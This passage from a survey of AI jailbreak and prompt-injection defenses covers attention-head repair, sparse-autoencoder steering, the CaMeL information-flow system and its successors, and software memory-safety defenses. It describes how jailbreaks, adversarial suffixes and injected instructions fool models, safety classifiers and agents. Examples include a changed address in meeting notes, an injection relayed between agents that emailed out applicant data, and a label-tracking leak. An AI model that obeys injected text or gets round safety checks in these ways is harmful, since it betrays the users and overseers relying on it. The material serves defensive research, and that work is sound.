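| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 94.9% | 65.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ASGuard | 19% | 88.0% | 72.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | No further training | 28% | 43.5% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 8% | 91.8% | 58.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | ASGuard | 9% | 69.2% | 60.6% |

ASGuard greatly reduced the weakness and left general knowledge almost unchanged, but it increased false refusals. Llama refused more than twice as many of the harmless requests as before, and Qwen more than five times as many, which does not fit Park and colleagues' description of the repair as "surgical". Representation bending, which doesn't single out any heads, cut the attack's success on Qwen from 51% to 30% without increasing false refusals.

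To judge whether finding the heads helped, one has to compare ASGuard with ordinary fine-tuning at the same false refusal rate. Park and colleagues also tested a mixture with only 5% refusals, which gave Llama an attack success rate of 21% and a false refusal rate of 50.8%. If intermediate mixtures fell on a straight line between the two that they tested, one that matched ASGuard's 66.8% false refusal rate would have an attack success rate of about

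21 − 18 × (66.8 − 50.8) / (80.3 − 50.8) ≈ 11%.

ASGuard's rate was 8%. The same estimate gives 22% for Qwen, compared with 8% with ASGuard, and 17% for OLMo, compared with 9%. The comparison isn't possible for Gemma because the 5% mixture cut its knowledge score to 43.1%.

These rough estimates suggest that ASGuard does better than fine-tuning alone. They don't show that the benefit comes from choosing the right heads, since scaling other heads during fine-tuning might help too. The examples used to find the heads and the requests in the main test also came from the same collection of 100 harmful requests, which may make the repair look better than it is.

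The repair aimed at verb tense also reduced the success of other attacks. On Llama, it cut the success rate of one standard automated attack from 15% to 1%, and of another published attack from 30% to 15%. When Park and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for each of those attacks, the rates were 1% and 13%, so the verb-tense repair worked almost as well as repairs aimed at them directly. Together with the false refusals, this suggests that ASGuard mostly made the model more likely to refuse in general.

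None of the three attacks was designed to defeat ASGuard. When Park and colleagues traced the repaired Llama, ten of the heads they had identified no longer appeared in the jailbreak circuits, but one remained and two new ones had appeared. An attacker might be able to exploit those heads. Park and colleagues add that the method depends on locating a weakness in a few components, and that some small models are too sensitive to tolerate changes to their attention heads.

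### Named features compared with plain activations

Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would help detect harmful requests better than ordinary probes, which can rely on coincidental patterns in their training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features from the autoencoder should have fewer such patterns to rely on, and so should work better on jailbreaks absent from its training data.

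Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran the Google DeepMind test that Hendrycks and Hiscott cited against mechanistic interpretability. They tried their detectors on new kinds of jailbreak. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* reports that a linear probe, a simpler method than sparse autoencoders, did better than they did, performed very well and took little compute. As a result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

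Other tests support the same conclusion. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that features at first seemed good at exposing misleading patterns in data, but simple methods could do about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that promising results repeatedly misled them, then disappeared once they found a strong method for comparison.

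The features an autoencoder finds may also differ from the ones the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

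### CC-Delta: steering with features

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used features to change a model's behavior instead of detecting attacks. Their method, CC-Delta, compares pairs of prompts, one containing only a harmful request and the other containing the same request inside a jailbreak. It averages each feature's activation over only the request's tokens, which are the same in both prompts. The difference between the two averages shows how the jailbreak changes the model's representation of the request.

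A statistical test then keeps the features that shift consistently in one direction. CC-Delta ranks them by the size of the typical shift relative to its variation, and uses the top *n*. While the model writes an answer, the program pushes those features back toward their values for the plain request:

*z*′ = *z* + *α*(*m* · Δ),

where Δ is the list of average differences, *m* is 1 for each selected feature and 0 for the rest, and *α* sets the strength. The program rebuilds the activations from *z*′ and adds back the error, so that the model keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

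Suppose three features average (5, 0, 2) in the plain request and (1, 0, 2.5) inside the jailbreak, so Δ is (4, 0, −0.5). If the test selects only the first feature and *α* is 1, that feature's strength rises by 4. If the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), this adds (2.4, 3.2) to the activations. The addition is the same at every token, so a developer can calculate it once and run the model without the autoencoder, with almost no extra computation.

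Assogba and colleagues found the features with 2,020 pairs of prompts from five kinds of jailbreak. They tested CC-Delta on four small open-weight models against thirteen kinds, including eight they had not used to find the features. They mainly compared it with plain steering, which adds the average difference between the activations themselves. For each method, they chose the settings that blocked the most attacks without reducing any of three measures of usefulness by more than a fixed amount. CC-Delta did better than plain steering on all four models, and its advantage was larger against unfamiliar attacks.

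The comparison with other defenses was more mixed. Latent adversarial training blocked more attacks than CC-Delta on three of the models, though a developer can't adjust its strength after training. On Llama 3.1 8B, it blocked about as many attacks but reduced the model's usefulness more. Circuit breakers scored badly mainly because their answers were not fluent. This part of the comparison is unfair because Assogba and colleagues measured fluency on answers to harmful requests, which circuit breakers are designed to turn into gibberish.

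Stronger steering also made the models worse at following ordinary instructions. The evaluation measured usefulness by general knowledge, instruction following and fluency, but not by false refusal rate. The strongest attack automatically revised its prompts up to 20 times in response to the model's answers. It was not designed to defeat CC-Delta, so it is a weaker test than the adaptive attacks that broke circuit breakers and JBShield.

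### Why detection and steering can give different results

The Google DeepMind and CC-Delta results are compatible, because a detector and a steering method need different things from features. An autoencoder calculates its features from the activations, so they cannot contain information that the activations lack, and they omit whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Features can therefore help a detector only by stopping it from learning coincidental patterns in its training data, and the linear probes in Google DeepMind's test were little affected by such patterns.

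Steering a model can affect more than the developer intends. Suppose the model's activations on jailbreaks differ from those on plain requests by (4, 3), where the 4 reflects whether the model treats the request as harmful and the 3 the writing style of the training examples. A detector can learn to give the style little weight, but plain steering with the whole difference also shifts the style on every token, including in harmless conversations. If separate features represent harmfulness and style, a developer can change one without changing the other.

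Assogba and colleagues' tests of CC-Delta support this explanation. When they used all the differences instead of selecting features, the model became safe but not very useful. When they matched request tokens but steered plain activations, stronger steering no longer made the model safer. The benefit therefore came from selecting among features, which plain steering cannot do.

Part of the result may also be explained by what the features were compared with. Google DeepMind compared them with trained probes, which are strong detectors, while CC-Delta's closest competitor was a simple average. Since CC-Delta adds one list of numbers to the activations, a program could search for such a list directly, without an autoencoder. If it found one that worked as well, the advantage of features would disappear, as it did in the studies of probes.

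CC-Delta also makes little use of the features' names. A statistical test chooses the features, so nobody has to understand what they mean, and an effective defense often needs tens or hundreds of them. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts at steering may have failed partly because they used only a handful of features and relied on automatically written descriptions of them.

### Explaining attacks without repairing the weakness

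Several other studies explain attacks by changing the parts of a model that the attacks exploit. *Circuit Discovery Helps To Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, by Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, identifies circuits in Llama 2 7B that start a compliant answer to a jailbreak. Disabling these circuits for the first token of the answer cut attack success by up to 80%. But a model may use some of the same parts to start harmless answers, so a developer would have to check for false refusals before using this as a defense.

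Two studies examined attacks that add a random-looking string to a request, and both traced the attacks' success to how the string attracts the model's attention. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports a targeted countermeasure that roughly halved attack success. In *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026), weakening the string's influence reduced attack success by up to 84%, and strengthening that influence increased it by up to 276%. These experiments test the explanation well, but they cover one family of attacks, and attackers who write in ordinary language don't need such strings.

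In *JailbreakScope* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues looked for a pattern common to seven kinds of jailbreak on five models. They measured how much each attention head raised the score of a word such as "Sorry" compared with a word such as "Sure". In Llama 2 7B, one head contributed most to refusals and another to compliant answers. *JailbreakScope* concludes that, compared with plain harmful requests, all the jailbreaks weaken the refusal head and strengthen the compliance head.

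Their measurements vary more than that between attacks. On Llama 2 7B, one attack cut the refusal head's activity to 10% of its normal level on harmful requests and raised the compliance head's activity to its full level on harmless ones. Another raised the compliance head almost as far but left the refusal head at 99.97% of normal. A third reduced the refusal head to 76% and left the compliance head close to zero. A monitor that tracked only one of these heads would miss some attacks.

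He and colleagues also found that jailbreaks with a larger effect on these heads tended to score as more harmless on a probe, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. But they calculated each head's contribution to the output without altering the heads, so this is weaker causal evidence than Park and colleagues had for their heads.

*JailbreakScope* proposes a defense but reports no test of it. The detector would block a prompt before the model starts its answer if both the probe and the heads gave suspicious readings. This rule could fail the way JBShield did, when attackers suppressed one of the two signals it required. *JailbreakScope* also proposes to keep checking while the model writes, which might catch some of the attacks that pass the first check.

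An explanation can also help attackers before it helps defenders. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) traced how automated attacks fool four small safety classifiers. The researchers found a small set of neurons that these attacks repeatedly exploit, and used their interpretation of the neurons to build new attacks, which also worked on classifiers about ten times larger. They did not test a defense based on these findings.

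Training a classifier not to use the shortcuts that such a study exposes may not make it robust. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that many safety classifiers rely too heavily on particular keywords and become much less accurate when the keywords change. Reducing that reliance was not enough to make the classifiers robust, because they also had to learn to use the text's meaning and intent.

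## CaMeL: limiting what a deceived model can do

The defenses in the earlier cases try to keep attackers from fooling a model or its filters. Containment assumes that some attackers will succeed and limits what the fooled model can do next. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced a containment system called CaMeL, which protects AI agents (models that use tools such as email) against prompt injection. CaMeL treats the models inside it as closed boxes, so its developers did not need to know anything about activations or refusal directions.

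### One model plans and another reads

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL extends a design that Willison proposed two years earlier. In that design, a privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, but has no tools. The privileged model never sees the untrusted text and refers to it only by name, so instructions hidden in the text cannot reach the model that could carry them out.

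Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. In CaMeL, the privileged model acts as a planner and turns the request into a program in a restricted version of Python. A simplified program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document does Bob want?", notes)
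address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes every tool call itself.

Suppose someone with access to the notes has added an instruction to email all the user's files to an outsider. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only supply a value for `name` or `address`. The planner wrote the program before the interpreter opened the notes, and the program doesn't send any other files.

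A more careful attacker writes in the notes that Bob has a new address, and gives their own. The program then runs as planned and sends the document to the attacker. Willison had not noticed this gap in the two-model design until Debenedetti and colleagues pointed it out.

CaMeL closes the gap by attaching labels, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the labels as recording where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions. This technique, information-flow tracking, dates from the 1970s.

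| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that other people can edit | People at the meeting |
| `name`, `address` | The quarantined model's reading of `notes` | People at the meeting |
| `document` | The user's files, chosen using `name` | The user and Bob |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call and its labels and allows or denies it. An email policy might allow an attachment to go only to its permitted readers. The attacker's address isn't among them, so the interpreter can block the email or ask the user to approve the address. It doesn't need to recognize the injection or detect that a model has been fooled. But if the system has no record of Bob's real address, the same policy will also stop the harmless email.

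### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee, control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can determine which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a branch. CaMeL also guarantees that no tool call goes ahead unless the policy allows it.

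Both guarantees hold only if the user's request, the system's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, the interpreter tracks labels correctly, and the policies forbid harmful actions. Even then, an attacker can cause any mistake that the plan and policies permit. In the example, a false document name in the notes could make the assistant send Bob the wrong file, as long as he is allowed to read it.

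Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found errors in the label tracking. The following program, based on a classic example from computer security, reveals whether a secret bank balance is above 10,000:

```
rich = True
flag = True
if balance > 10000: flag = False
if flag: rich = False
if rich: send_email(to=outsider, body="rich")
```

If the balance is above 10,000, `flag` becomes false and the interpreter labels it secret. It then skips the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when it runs a line that changes the variable, but here skipping the line reveals information about the balance. A prompt injection can't make the planner write this program, because the planner never reads the attacker's text, but the planner could write something similar by accident.

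The second leak comes from the part of CaMeL that runs outside the interpreter and retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

Garby and colleagues responded with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and used a computer to check their proof that its tracking is sound. Roughly, this means that changing secret or untrusted inputs cannot change what an observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. A developer can override this protection only with an explicit command. The proof concerns the software around the model, so it holds however badly the model behaves. It also avoids the need for proofs about a neural network's behavior, which become impractical at the size of a chatbot.

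### Results on AgentDojo

The standard test for these systems is AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. It combines 97 harmless tasks with a set of attackers' goals, making 949 tests in the current version. Researchers measure how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that the system completed 67% of tasks, the figure that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites. The revised version reported 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The drop in task completion depends heavily on the model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as 53.6% of harmless tasks completed and no successful attacks. In that paper's own test, GPT-4o without a defense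 completed 83.0% of the tasks, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policies. Some of the attack tests did not finish, so the table includes only those that did.

| Model | Policies | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks blocked |
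|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |

Separating the planner from untrusted text stopped nearly all the attacks, even without the policies. In about two-thirds of the banking tests, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Adding the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but also blocked almost half of the harmless tasks the agent could otherwise complete.

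In two of the attacks that succeeded without policies, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner wrote a program that would carry out whatever commands the file contained, which let the attacker choose the actions.

AgentDojo's attacks are too weak to show how CaMeL compares with other defenses. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a simple filter in which a language model removes suspicious instructions from each tool's output. With GPT-4o, the filter also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 74.1% of harmless tasks, far more than with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no added defense. They warn against concluding that the model is immune, because large public competitions have found successful injections against every leading model tested.

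CaMeL's guarantee is therefore a stronger argument for it than its benchmark score. A filter that stops every attack in a benchmark may fail against a new one, as many did when Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. An attacker cannot add a step to a CaMeL plan by rewording an attack, because the planner never reads the attacker's text.

### Policies, plans and misleading text

Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect large organizations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. A system can ask the user to approve doubtful actions instead, but Willison worries that people who are asked constantly will approve requests without thinking. In the example, a user who did this would send Bob's document to the attacker.

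Some tasks also require untrusted text to shape the plan. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planner cannot choose the tools without knowing what is on the list. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) classifies AgentDojo's tasks by whether the tool calls they need depend on data the agent reads. By the paper's percentages, the calls depend on such data in about 20 of the 97 tasks, including more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

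Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, designed FIDES, a system that allows some of this dependence. Its planner works one step at a time and can send the quarantined model a question with only a few possible answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker may be able to change the answer from yes to no, but can't use it to pass the planner a new instruction.

FIDES's developers tested it on AgentDojo without restricting answers in this way, because they considered the restriction unnecessary for most of the tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. Task completion fell from 75.0% to 59.0% in the office tasks and from 98.8% to 52.5% in banking.

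Neither system ensures that the text a user receives is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The agent still sends the summary to the right person, so it doesn't break any rule about actions. Tallam and Miller describe a document with a hidden instruction to forward the file to an outside address. If the instruction appears in the summary, the user might follow it even though the agent did not.

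### Extensions and deployments in 2026

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together, even if each one has its own CaMeL system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database and another posted a summary on Slack. A coordinating agent put the summary, which included an instruction hidden in the database, into its message to the Slack agent. The Slack agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planner obeyed the instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

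The remedy sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL system for each agent and zero with the remedy. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeL systems reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The remedy reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Adding policies, which these tests did not use, would probably have reduced completion further.

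In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that click and type on a screen. Because the planner cannot see the screen, it has to prepare for many situations. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues report that the system keeps up to 57% of an undefended agent's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defense. The protected agent completed 62 of them within five attempts at each, but only 31 on the first attempt.

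A misleading image can still send such an agent down the wrong branch of its plan, for example by making an advertisement look like a button the agent expects. Policies help little here, because a click has no fixed meaning for a program to check. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm each choice, but their attacks got past both checks.

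CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before it runs. It can enforce rules about the order of actions, such as requiring an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. It searches every path through the plan for violations and reports any it finds to the planner, which can then try again. This avoids running a long task that a policy would block at the last step. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, though, it may reject some safe plans.

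Other designs give up some of CaMeL's strictness to complete more tasks. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) lets the planning model see short summaries of protected data, but a separate program must approve the exact action and recipient. With GPT-4o mini, this reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 31.5% to 0.6%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it reduced the attack success rate from about 92% to zero.

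Garby and colleagues' agent lets the planner approve a particular use of untrusted data before reading any of it. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file that the attacker had changed. Tracking where the data came from could not distinguish the attacker's payment from the real one, because either would have come from the file the user had told the agent to follow.

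Information-flow tracking has also reached commercial software. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises developers to assume that an attacker or a model's mistake can trigger any action an agent is able to take for its user.

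### Harmful actions and harmful text

CaMeL does not stop a user who wants dangerous information. Suppose a user asks an agent protected by CaMeL how to make nerve gas. The request comes from the user, so the system treats it as trusted. The planner writes a program that asks a model for the answer and displays it. The program uses no untrusted data and sends nothing to an outsider, so the information-flow checks don't block it. Whether the user gets an answer depends on refusal training and filters, as it would without CaMeL.

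An ordinary program can often stop a harmful action by checking a recipient, an amount of money or a file name. To stop harmful text, it would have to judge what the text means, which would make it a content filter with the same weaknesses as other filters. A label listing permitted readers doesn't help, because the user who asked for the answer is the person who shouldn't read it.

Some jailbreaks fall between these cases. If a user persuades an agent to break into a company's computers, the provider can prevent the attack by limiting the agent's network access, much as a sandbox confines an ordinary program. But if the user instead asks for the attack code and runs it elsewhere, the harm again comes from the text the model writes.

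### Controls on accounts and access

A provider can still control who may ask for sensitive information and how many times they can try. It can also limit how long a jailbreak works. None of these measures requires knowledge of the model's internals.

Suspending accounts limits repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the provider closes an account after ten attempts, the chance of at least one success per account is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. An attacker would need about 7 accounts for an even chance of success and 30 for a 95% chance. Identity checks make each new account harder to get, so the two measures work better together. They are less effective against an attacker who has already developed a reliable jailbreak on another model and needs only a few attempts.

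Providers can also offer different levels of access. Strict filters block some harmless questions from experts, so a provider could keep them for anonymous users and relax them for researchers whose identity and work it has checked. The risk then is that the checks approve the wrong person, or that approved users share their accounts or criminals steal them.

Monitoring an account over time can reveal a harmful project that its owner has divided into harmless questions, unless the owner spreads the questions across several accounts or companies.

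Rapid response means finding new jailbreaks and updating the safeguards before many people use them. Peng and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024) by generating variations on one example of each jailbreak strategy and training an input filter on them. The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for jailbreaks similar to the examples, and by more than 15 for less similar ones. The method helps only after the provider has discovered a jailbreak, so an attacker who keeps one secret may use it for a long time. Even the ten days that Anthropic allowed for simple repairs may be too long against automated attackers that need only a day or two.

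It is hard to tell how much these measures reduce misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of biological safeguards did not separate the effect of monitoring and faster repairs from that of better safety training, and Anthropic's public challenge tested its filters largely without such measures. In a better test, attackers would have a limited number of accounts, and testers would suspend any suspicious ones and fix each weakness as it appeared. The results would apply only to models that a company runs itself, because people who download an open-weight model need no account.

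## Memory-safety attacks: how software security advanced with partial understanding

Limits on accounts, tools and network access come from ordinary computer security, where defenders have spent decades protecting programs that nobody fully understands. One of their longest struggles has been against memory-safety attacks, in which an attacker makes a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. Defenders understood the machine and the attacks, but they made most of their progress without understanding whole programs.

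### A buffer overflow

A program keeps temporary data in a region of memory called the stack. Each function, a reusable piece of the program, stores its data there along with a return address, the place where the processor should continue when the function ends. Suppose a function written in C reserves a 16-byte buffer for a user's name, with one character per byte, and the next 8 bytes hold the return address. Real layouts are slightly more complicated.

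| Bytes | Purpose | After the input "Maria" | After a 24-character input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | Buffer for the name | "Maria" and unused space | The first 16 characters |
| 17 to 24 | Return address | Unchanged | The last 8 characters |

C's simplest copying function copies the whole input, even if it doesn't fit. The last 8 characters of the longer input replace the return address, so when the function ends, the processor continues from whatever address those characters represent. If an attacker puts machine instructions in the first 16 bytes and the buffer's address in the last 8, the processor runs those instructions with all the program's permissions.

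A line of code that rejects any name too long for the buffer fixes this bug. But a large program copies data in thousands of places, and programmers overlook some of them. Defenders therefore wanted protections that would work even when nobody had found the bug.

### Protection without finding the bug

A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can add a stack canary, a secret random number between the buffer and the return address. An overflow that runs straight from the buffer to the return address has to overwrite the canary. Just before the function ends, the program checks the number and stops if it has changed.

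On 64-bit Linux, the canary usually has 56 random bits, so a guess succeeds about 1 time in 72 quadrillion (2^56). If the program picks a new canary after every crash, an attacker needs about 5 × 10^16 guesses for an even chance of success. At a thousand guesses a second, that would take about 1.6 million years.

The protection can be far weaker in practice. Some servers handle each connection with a fresh copy of the same process, and every copy has the same canary. An attacker can then overwrite the canary one byte at a time and see which value doesn't cause a crash. Seven random bytes take at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 guesses. Canaries also fail if another bug reveals the secret number, and they don't protect data that an overflow reaches before the canary.

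Non-executable memory defends against another step of the attack. The operating system marks the stack as data, and the processor stops the program if it tries to run instructions from there. Attackers responded by reusing instructions already in the program. They overwrite the stack with a series of addresses, each pointing to a useful fragment of existing code.

To do that, they need to know where the fragments are. Address randomization loads the parts of a program at different positions each time it starts. With 16 random bits, typical of older 32-bit systems, there are 65,536 possible positions, and an attacker who can make 100 attempts a second can try them all in about 11 minutes. With 28 bits, a common figure on 64-bit Linux, the same search takes about a month. A bug that reveals a single address can make the search unnecessary, because everything in the same block of code moves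 together.

Control-flow integrity limits where a program can jump. The compiler works out the legitimate destinations for jumps whose targets are chosen at run time, and adds a check before each jump. The check blocks a jump into the middle of a function, but an attacker may still find a useful destination among the permitted ones. Some attacks change data instead of a jump's target. If an overflow changes a variable that records whether the user is an administrator, the program follows a permitted path with the wrong permissions, much as CaMeL could follow its plan and still use an address supplied by an attacker.

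Sandboxing is designed for the case where an attacker has already taken control of a program. For example, a web browser runs a page's code in a process that can't open the user's files. To get out, an attacker usually needs a second bug, in the sandbox or the operating system, and attackers do find such combinations. Jeff Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, warns in *Rust in Android* (2025) that when memory bugs are common, attackers can chain them to get past even the defenses designed to stop memory attacks.

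### Testing and patching at scale

Another approach is to find the bugs before attackers do. A fuzzer runs a program millions of times on altered inputs and records any crash. Good fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the program and alter those further. Companies also pay outsiders to report flaws, through bug bounties, and release fixes in regular updates. Anthropic runs a bounty for jailbreaks. Android's November 2026 updates fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). The worst let an attacker run code on a phone remotely without the owner doing anything.

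People can fuzz a program without understanding it, but the fuzzer needs a clear sign of failure, such as a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Jailbreaks are similar in this respect, because a jailbroken model writes a fluent answer instead of crashing, and someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues found that the measured success rate of jailbreaks can depend heavily on that judgment.

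AI has made testing much more productive. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and grades the worst failure each model causes on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. With one run at each of about 7,000 entry points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each caused at least a basic crash in 150 to 175 cases, even though the projects had already been through automated testing. AI companies have also begun to grade jailbreaks by severity.

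Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed about 91%. The projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May 2026, but only 97 fixes, equal to about 6% of the reports, had reached the projects' code.

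AI also helps attackers get past the protections that remain when a bug goes unfixed. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Canaries and randomization still block many attacks, but defenders can no longer count on attackers needing skill and patience to get around them.

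### Removing a whole class of bugs

Programmers can avoid most memory bugs by using a memory-safe language. In Rust, the compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, and it adds a length check wherever it can't determine in advance whether data will fit. If a Rust program received the 24-character name, it would stop with an error instead of writing past the sixteenth byte. The compiler adds the check automatically, whatever the program is for, so the programmer doesn't have to remember it.

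Google has been writing more of Android's new code in Rust and less in C++. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In 2025, they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%.

Vander Stoep also reported that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one bug is uncertain, but the Poisson calculation applied earlier to Anthropic's probe gives an upper limit of 5.57 / 5, or about 1.1 per million lines, which is still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The comparison probably favors Rust somewhat, because people have had longer to find the bugs in older code.

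The one Rust vulnerability was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, and Google fixed it before a public release. It occurred in code marked as unsafe, which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust code and lets programmers do things that the compiler cannot fully check, such as controlling hardware. Attackers could not have exploited the bug on phones that use Android's standard memory allocator, which surrounds large blocks of data with guard pages that the program isn't allowed to touch. The overflow hit a guard page and crashed the program, which also helped Google find the bug.

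Memory-safe code did not slow Google's developers down. They had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and reviewing Rust code took about 25% less time. By contrast, most defenses against jailbreaks cause false refusals or require more computing power.

### Proving that a program cannot fail

Rust's compiler enforces general rules about memory, but it can't tell whether a program does what its developers want. Developers can show this through formal verification. They write a specification, an exact statement of what the code should do, and prove mathematically that the code always meets it. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step of the proof.

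For a long time, formal verification took too much work for all but a few projects. seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts CompCert, a verified C compiler, at about 3 person-years. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering.

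Within a year, AI had made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced work with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The work started with existing fuzz tests, each of which tries many inputs at one entry point to a library. Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes could make the test program fail. The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all.

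EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs show that each test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), they total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

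These guarantees have clear limits:

- They cover 239 entry points, so a program that uses one of the libraries in another way may still fail.
- They apply to code compiled for RISC-V chips and running as a single thread, which means that it does only one thing at a time. Most computers and phones use other chips.
- They depend on a mathematical model of the chip and of Linux, and on a fixed memory budget.
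- A program that meets them can still give a wrong answer, as long as it doesn't crash.

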